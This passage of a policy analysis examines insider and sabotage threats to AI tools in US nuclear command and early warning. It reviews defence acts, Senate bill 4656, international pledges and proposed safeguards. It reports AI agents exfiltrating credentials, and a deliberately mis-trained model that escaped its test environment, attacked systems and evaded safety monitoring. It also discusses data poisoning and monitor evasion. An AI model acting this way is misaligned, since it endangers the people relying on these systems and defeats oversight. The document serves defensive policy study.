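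IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* summarises a WIRED investigation alleging that a contractor connected a personal coding agent to a system on the Pentagon's unclassified network. The agent reportedly ran there with administrative access for about two months and apparently sent passwords and a network map to an outside website. Accenture says the allegations were independently investigated and have no merit. If WIRED is right, the agent became an insider by inheriting all of the contractor's legitimate access.

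It would help to give each agent its own identity, an audit trail and a quick way to shut it off. Nitin Pillai of the security company Appgate proposed this at an industry event on 2 December, where Gary Barlet of Illumio called agents potentially "the most dangerous insider threat" agencies would ever face (MeriTalk's *AI Agents Could Become Agencies’ ‘Most Dangerous Insider Threat,’ Experts Warn*). Both companies sell security products, which may explain some of the alarm. Most of the specialists interviewed for Nextgov/FCW's *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (2026) thought existing security practices still worked and that agents mainly add speed and scale. One of them, Duncan Greatwood of Xage Security, advised agencies to make forbidden actions technically impossible, because an agent can get around an instruction.

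A human insider could also change an agent's goals. The simplest way is to alter its standing instructions, so a second person should approve changes to them. An insider might also be able to redirect agents by writing to the channel they use to message each other. OpenAI found that its agents did not consistently distrust goals that other agents passed along.

Training can also turn an AI system into an insider threat, though more slowly. Companies train agents on many practice tasks, and a badly designed task can reward cheating. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model the company deliberately trained on 80 flawed tasks from its own collection. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tried to get around safety monitoring. Anthropic's released models did not go that far in the same simulations.

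During a review this spring, Anthropic flagged various problems in more than 10% of the practice tasks it was using. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed tasks in training. A reviewer who did this deliberately would appear careless. But such a reviewer would probably need to keep many bad tasks in use, and could not be sure how the trained agent would behave. Independently rechecking dismissed warnings would address both mistakes and sabotage.

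Threats that combine a human insider with an AI system have received less attention than either alone. Anthropic (2025) judged that its models as of summer 2025 posed no significant risk of sabotage, but its risk report excluded threats in which people's intentional harm plays a central part. Those threats may matter most to a defence ministry.

### Agents and nuclear systems

No public evidence shows an AI agent acting on its own authority inside NC3, and none of the incidents companies have disclosed is known to have involved a nuclear system. The closest announced project is probably the Pentagon's Agent Network, which is developing agents for battle management and decision support, from campaign planning to carrying out strikes. Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) describes the project but does not mention nuclear command. The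 Air Force's planned agent for Minuteman maintenance records is closer to the weapons, but its job is to gather data.

The lack of reported incidents is weak reassurance. One of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January and went unnoticed until August, when staff were assembling records for an outside review. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, told Gallagher, Manson and Robertson in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*, "We actually have no idea how widespread autonomous AI hacking is". An agency that found such a case on a classified network might never publish it.

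The risk depends heavily on what a tool can do. A launch classifier that can only output "launch" or "not launch" cannot delete logs or send messages, so the insider argument hardly applies to it. It applies much more to an agent that gathers intelligence reports or maintains the classifier's software. Closed networks would keep such agents off the internet, but not out of each other's systems. ExecutiveGov's *Intelligence Community CIOs Warn Autonomous AI Agents Are Reshaping Cyber Threat Landscape* reports that about 600 organisations connect to the main top-secret network, according to Edacheril Mathew, chief information officer of the Defense Intelligence Agency, and that he wants clearly defined limits on what AI may do there.

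An AI agent that supports nuclear command or early warning should be able to read reports but not edit them, and should have no access to training data, alert thresholds or its own logs. It also needs an acceptable way to report failure. Otherwise, an agent told to find a missile launcher that has left the area might keep trying, like the OpenAI agents that kept working on problems they could not solve.

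Military staff will also use these agents in exercises, where the 2026 incidents suggest a precaution. Anthropic now advises testers to tell a model what it must not do, instead of assuring it that its surroundings are harmless. If someone left an agent in its exercise configuration after the exercise ended, its instructions would wrongly describe live warning data as simulated, and the agent might explain away evidence that the data was real.

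## What governments require and how to judge whether safeguards are in place

A military could probably neglect many of the precautions against tampering without breaking any public law. The United States has rules about tampering, but they do not single out nuclear systems, and its rules about AI in nuclear systems barely cover tampering. International pledges mostly concern who decides to use nuclear weapons, but a human could still make that decision based on corrupted information.

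### American law

Section 1638 of the annual US defence act for fiscal 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, is about AI and nuclear deterrence. Half of it is a "sense of Congress", a non-binding opinion that AI could strengthen early-warning networks and that officials must take care not to make strategic systems easier to compromise. The other half declares it US policy that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It refers to the functioning of weapons, the validation of communications from command authorities, and the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action.

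The section does not require any official to test a model, vet an engineer or report an incident, so an inspector would struggle to find anyone in breach of it. Like the Pentagon's surety standards, the policy does not cover false warnings, so a saboteur could mislead a president without affecting any of the three things the policy protects.

Section 1512 of the act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to establish a security policy for all the AI and machine-learning systems it uses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The policy must address data poisoning and unauthorised access, among other risks. It should therefore cover a missile-warning classifier, which the Air Force's nuclear software manual probably does not. Section 1513 orders physical and cyber security requirements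 for the AI that the Pentagon buys. These could apply to vendors' engineers, whom nuclear vetting mostly does not cover.

How much either section protects against insiders depends on the policy the Pentagon writes. Congress wants that policy to extend existing cybersecurity frameworks, and officials who start from those may concentrate on break-ins. But an engineer with a valid password can poison data without any unauthorised access, so a policy designed to counter insiders would limit what authorised people can change alone.

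Other sections of the 2026 act are less directly relevant. Section 1533 sets up a team to write testing and security standards for AI models across the department. Section 6601 requires the NSA to produce guidance against theft or sabotage of AI by foreign states. Section 1532 bars the Pentagon, with some exceptions, from using AI from DeepSeek or from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The ban removes some doubtful models, but a foreign intelligence service can also recruit someone at an American company. The Congressional Research Service's summary of these sections does not mention nuclear command.

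### The unfinished act for fiscal 2027

The next defence act might turn the policy on launch decisions into a prohibition. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on 10 June 2026. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would ban AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It would still allow AI to help choose nuclear targets.

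The draft's less prominent provisions matter more against insider threats. The Pentagon would have to keep a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If staff recorded every odd output, investigators might notice a pattern in outputs that each looked like ordinary error. The Pentagon's operational test director would have to ensure that systems work against "adaptive adversaries", but this year's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. After such a cut, the office would be unlikely to spend months searching a model for hidden triggers.

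The House committee's version also includes a programme to track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. It adds a framework for approving AI models faster on the Pentagon's shared platforms. Faster approval may suit office software, but a tool on the same platform that is linked to nuclear systems would go through the same shortened checks unless someone exempted it.

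On 14 July the Senate voted 50–46 to take up its version of the act, too few votes to overcome a filibuster (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026)). Democrats were objecting to the war in Iran. The House passed its own version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, under a rule that tied it to a disputed voting law (Lee, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (2026)). In mid-November, with Democrats about to take control of both chambers, The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the act's future as uncertain. Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle it together with defence spending, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. If the act fails, the policy in section 1638 will stay as it is, with no prohibition to back it.

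### Senate bill 4656

The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), Senate bill 4656, does name insiders, poisoned data and backdoors. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced it on 2 June, and it went to the Armed Services Committee. The committee's own draft mostly followed a different bill and left out Gillibrand's ban on AI in nuclear targeting.

Under the bill, companies that supply large AI models to the Pentagon would have to report certain incidents. They would have 72 hours from discovery to report

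- stolen model weights
- attempts by a foreign adversary to get at a model, including through insiders or compromised staff
- a compromised supplier
- tampering with training data, system prompts, safety filters, tests or update mechanisms

They would have seven days to report a backdoor or a worrying change in a model's behaviour. The Pentagon would then have seven days to tell the House and Senate armed services committees.

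The two deadlines work poorly together. A company that finds a backdoor often will not know yet whether someone poisoned the data or the model learned a false shortcut on its own, so it could reasonably take the full week. Seven days is tolerable in peacetime, but it is a long time for a warning crew to keep using a tool its maker already doubts. The bill lists the Pentagon offices that must receive each report, including the chief information officer and Cyber Command. STRATCOM is not on the list, although the defense secretary could add it.

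The reporting duty also covers only companies that develop or provide a "frontier" model, meaning a general-purpose or other large model that the secretary designates. A firm that labelled launch recordings or built a classifier with two million weights would not have to report, even though its staff are among the people who could do the most damage to a missile-warning tool. The bill is better suited to intelligence tools built from commercial language models, where the vendor's staff are the main worry.

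Before the Pentagon could use a "high-consequence" application in operations, the bill would require an official at the level of under secretary or above to confirm in writing that it had passed realistic tests. The Pentagon would also need logs, continuous monitoring and a fallback in case the tool failed or someone compromised it. These requirements are sensible, but it is unclear whether they would apply to early warning. The bill's definition of a high-consequence application mentions any use relating to NC3. But the only nuclear weapons uses on its list of categories that the secretary must designate are target selection and launch, and another section bans AI from both. Adding "missile warning and attack assessment" to the list would make clear that the requirements apply to early warning.

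The official accountable for such a tool should have the information needed to understand its important outputs, "to the extent technically feasible". If the tool is a neural network, that exception could excuse nearly any gap in the information. The bill does not require vetting of engineers or a second person's approval of changes. It would mainly help the government learn about sabotage after a company had noticed it.

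### Pledges of human control

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Pranay Vaddi, formerly the senior arms control official on the US National Security Council, described the agreement to ChinaTalk as only a starting point. Shanahan, the retired general, wrote for the Arms Control Association that it is encouraging but nonbinding. He thinks it draws attention away from the danger that AI will give leaders false confidence in their information. An insider who corrupted a warning tool would not violate the agreement, because a human would still decide.

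In a 2022 United Nations working paper, the United States, Britain and France promised human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". This pledge is older than the agreement between Biden and Xi but broader, because the word "informing" covers warning and intelligence, which the later agreement leaves out. The paper does not mention AI, though, and the three governments could keep their promise to the letter while a saboteur controlled what an officer saw, since an officer who reads a corrupted display and passes the warning on is still involved. For the pledge to help against tampering, "control" would have to include control over who can change the data and the weights.

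Shanahan recounts that the US State Department put this wording into a draft declaration on responsible military use of AI, as a best practice for all governments. The published declaration does not mention nuclear weapons. The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* says that the declaration still stands, but that current US AI policy does not address nuclear command.

Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have not joined either pledge, so other governments have no promise to hold them to. This does not show that any of the five plans to automate a launch decision.

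Progress at the United Nations has been poor. António Guterres, the secretary-general, told the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in April that humanity must never give up control over nuclear weapons (RTTNews' *Number Of Nuclear Warheads On The Rise, UN Chief Warns* (2026)). The conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, as the previous two had. Negotiators had repeatedly diluted the text, removing a call for Russia and the United States to negotiate a successor to New START, the treaty on their arsenals that expired in February (Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026)). Russia alone blocked agreement in 2022, but the divisions in 2026 involved all five nuclear states that the treaty recognises, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

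States without nuclear weapons have been more direct. On 4 December 2026 the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons warned that AI in command and early-warning systems could raise the risks, and called on the nuclear states to ensure human control. The Straits Times' *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* reports that all nine nuclear states boycotted the meeting. The declaration is unusual in naming early warning, but the governments that made it have no such systems.

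None of these pledges commits a state to leave its rivals' warning systems alone. That seems a strange omission, since foreign states are probably the most capable tamperers, and a state that corrupts a rival's warnings could provoke a missile strike on itself. Nobody could verify such a promise, and intelligence services would resist it, but it would address the insider threat more directly than a promise about who makes the final decision.

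### What analysts propose

The Federation of American Scientists brought together more than 60 specialists in February 2026 and published the results in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). The report recommends assessing risk by first specifying what function an AI tool performs, what kind of system it is and what the humans do. The participants distinguished eight uses, from weapons research and maintenance to planning and the direction of forces. They considered weapons research less risky and thought the risk from decision support could be extreme.

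Assessing each application separately is better than treating "AI in NC3" as one thing. To cover insider threats, assessors also need to ask who can change each tool. A model that searches satellite pictures of missile bases shows why. The federation lists sorting imagery among the applications governments should try first, because failures there are easier to manage. That is reasonable if the danger is an accidental mistake, since an analyst can look at the picture again. But a patient saboteur might prefer this kind of tool, because many people can alter it, few of them have nuclear clearances, and a slight bias in its results would set off no alarm.

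The federation anticipates part of this. It wants agencies to prevent support tools from being used for more sensitive work without new tests, a new review and new authority. For example, an agency might buy the satellite tool to save analysts' time, and a year later officers might cite its rankings in briefings on nuclear alert levels. The people who train the tool would not have been vetted, because nobody would have decided to put AI into nuclear decision-making.

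The federation also proposes a testing regime designed for nuclear-related AI. It would look for deliberate manipulation and false alarms, and would test officers and software together. Participants acknowledged that the science of evaluating advanced models is young, and that a model can be very good at one task and unexpectedly bad at a similar one. Staffing the regime would also be difficult, because AI developers and nuclear officers rarely understand each other's fields. The federation suggests regular exchanges between them. These would increase the number of people who know where the weaknesses are, but that risk is probably worth taking.

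Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment, who wrote a paper for the meeting, is one of the few to mention personnel. He argues that the reliability programme will need to expand as AI spreads into nuclear command, and concedes that it has had lapses.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear state to conduct fail-safe reviews that take AI into account. These are comprehensive, independent and periodic examinations of a state's nuclear systems, meant to make accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons as unlikely as possible. The group argues that AI undermines three assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement stays central, and that engineers can test a technology adequately. It also doubts that human control is meaningful if leaders depend on assessments written by AI or have too little time to work without them.

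This proposal is the best suited to countering insider threats, because reviewers with a broad remit could trace a warning back to the people who labelled the data. The main objection is scale. Shanahan notes that the US Air Force alone owns over 100 NC3 systems, and that a staggering number of other networks feed into them or could. One team spending two weeks on each of 100 systems would need almost four years, during which a model with yearly updates would have changed three times. Reviewers would have to start with the components that could mislead a president on their own, and return whenever an agency gave a tool a new function.

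Independent review of these safeguards is hard to arrange. The reviewers need clearances and technical knowledge, and most people with both have worked for the programmes they would be reviewing. Their report would put every weakness they found in one document, so they would have to be counted as insiders too.

The Arms Control Association, the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and the European Leadership Network are looking for narrower measures. The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* describes their plan to draw up a menu of specific policies, test them in tabletop exercises in an American setting, and then ask experts on other nuclear states whether the policies would work there. The partners call earlier recommendations "tentative and scattershot", which is a fair criticism.

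The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* describes a possible firebreak. It suggests technical talks among nuclear states on automated barriers in command systems that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. Such a barrier could stop an agent from sending a command, but it would not stop a false report, because a report is not an action. An insider with access to the barrier's software could also alter that software. The association also wants militaries to report regularly on the AI they use in nuclear operations, and independent auditors to check them.

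A better crisis line is the confidence-building measure with the clearest use after sabotage. Participants at the February meeting mentioned CATALINK, a concept for more resilient communication between leaders that the Institute for Security and Technology has promoted. Such a line would not prevent tampering, but a government could use it to explain the precautions it took after a false warning. The other leader would have to believe the explanation, and a real attacker might offer the same one, so the line is most useful if officials have used it often in quiet times.

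### What would count as evidence

Policies and signatures show that a safeguard exists on paper, but not whether it works. The simplest way for an inspector to find out is to try to get past it.

Suppose a separate team slips 20 harmless false changes into a copy of a warning model's training data to test the second reviewer. If the reviewer catches them all, the inspector can say with 95% confidence that the reviewer would catch at least 86% of changes like those, because a reviewer with an 86% chance of catching each change would catch all 20 only about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰). A skilled insider's changes might be harder to spot, so the reviewer might catch a smaller share of them. The exercise must never touch the live data, and someone outside the project has to keep a list of the planted records, or an engineer could use the test as cover for leaving one in.

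Inspectors can also check whether approvals are genuine. They might pick 30 approved changes at random and ask each reviewer to explain the decision. If one approval in ten were a rubber stamp, the chance of finding at least one would be

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%

A lack of incident reports is poor evidence that safeguards are in place, since Anthropic took months to notice a break-in by one of its models. A file of near misses, false alarms and staff members' reports of their own mistakes is more reassuring than an empty one.

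Legislators can demand more openness than officials usually offer. In 1980 two senators published the number of false alerts in the US warning system and explained what had gone wrong, and the GAO later published the delays and cost overruns at NORAD. Neither account gave an enemy a way to break into the system. A similar report today could include how many people can change each warning model, what share of those people the government has vetted, and how many planted errors the reviewers caught.

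### How secrecy limits assurance between rivals

A government would find it hard to convince a rival that its warning system was sound, because the most convincing evidence is also the most useful to a saboteur. A rival with a copy of the AI model's weights could search for launches that the model misses. The names of the engineers would help it choose whom to recruit, and a description of the tests for tampering would help it evade them.

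Some evidence is safer to share. The United States already publishes its rules for vetting nuclear personnel, so Russian and Chinese officials can read them but cannot check whether commanders follow them. A government could also publish a checksum of its warning model's file. If it and a rival later agreed to an inspection, inspectors could confirm that the file had not changed since the checksum was published. They could not tell from the checksum whether someone had already tampered with the file, or whether it was the one running in the warning centre.

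Even with inspections, a government that promises it does not intend to launch by mistake cannot vouch for an insider it has not found. Rivals may therefore do better with arrangements that still work when the other side's warning system is corrupted, such as crisis lines and war plans that do not depend on launching within minutes. The Arms Control Association recommends moving towards such war plans.

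The table lists what an inspector or legislator could ask of the American system. The evidence columns are inferences, because no government has published such a checklist.

| Safeguard | Who requires it | Evidence that it works | Can outsiders see the evidence? | Could it reassure a rival? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human decides on nuclear use | US policy in the fiscal 2025 act and international pledges; Congress is considering a ban on AI launch decisions | Drills showing that no order can go out without a human act | The pledges, but not the drills | A little, as a statement of intent |
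| Satellite and radar data stay separate until a person compares them | US warning procedure; the defence acts do not mention it | Drills in which testers falsify one stream and the crew notices | No, though the rule is public | A little; proof would expose the sensors |
| Vetting of people who can change a model | Pentagon rules for nuclear posts, which do not name AI staff | A comparison of the people with access and the people vetted | The rules and perhaps totals, but not names | A little; names would help a recruiter |
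| A second person approves each change | Researchers recommend it; the defence acts leave it to the Pentagon | The share of planted errors that reviewers catch | Perhaps the totals | Hardly |
| Signed records of data and weights | Advice from the NSA and its partners; section 1512 may lead to a requirement | Auditors can trace randomly chosen records to their source | Only cleared auditors | Partly, through a published checksum |
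| Tests for hidden tampering | The Air Force manual for weapon software, which probably does not cover warning tools | Results on models that testers have tampered with on purpose | No, since secrecy protects the tests | No |
| Security checks on vendors | Section 1513 of the fiscal 2026 act | Audit reports, and contracts that allow inspections | Perhaps some contract terms | Hardly |
| Ability to work without the AI | Senate bill 4656 would require fallback procedures | Timed drills with the AI switched off | Perhaps a summary | Yes, to a degree, because a false warning would then be less likely to force a decision |
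| Incident reports | Senate bill 4656 and both drafts of the fiscal 2027 act would require some form of them | Near misses on file, and changes that followed from them | Congressional committees, and perhaps the public in totals | Sometimes, over a crisis line after an incident |
| Fail-safe review | Nobody outside government can impose one; the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the European Leadership Network recommend them | Reviewers from outside the programme, and the share of their recommendations that officials carry out | Perhaps a short public version | Partly, if both sides conduct one and publish its scope |
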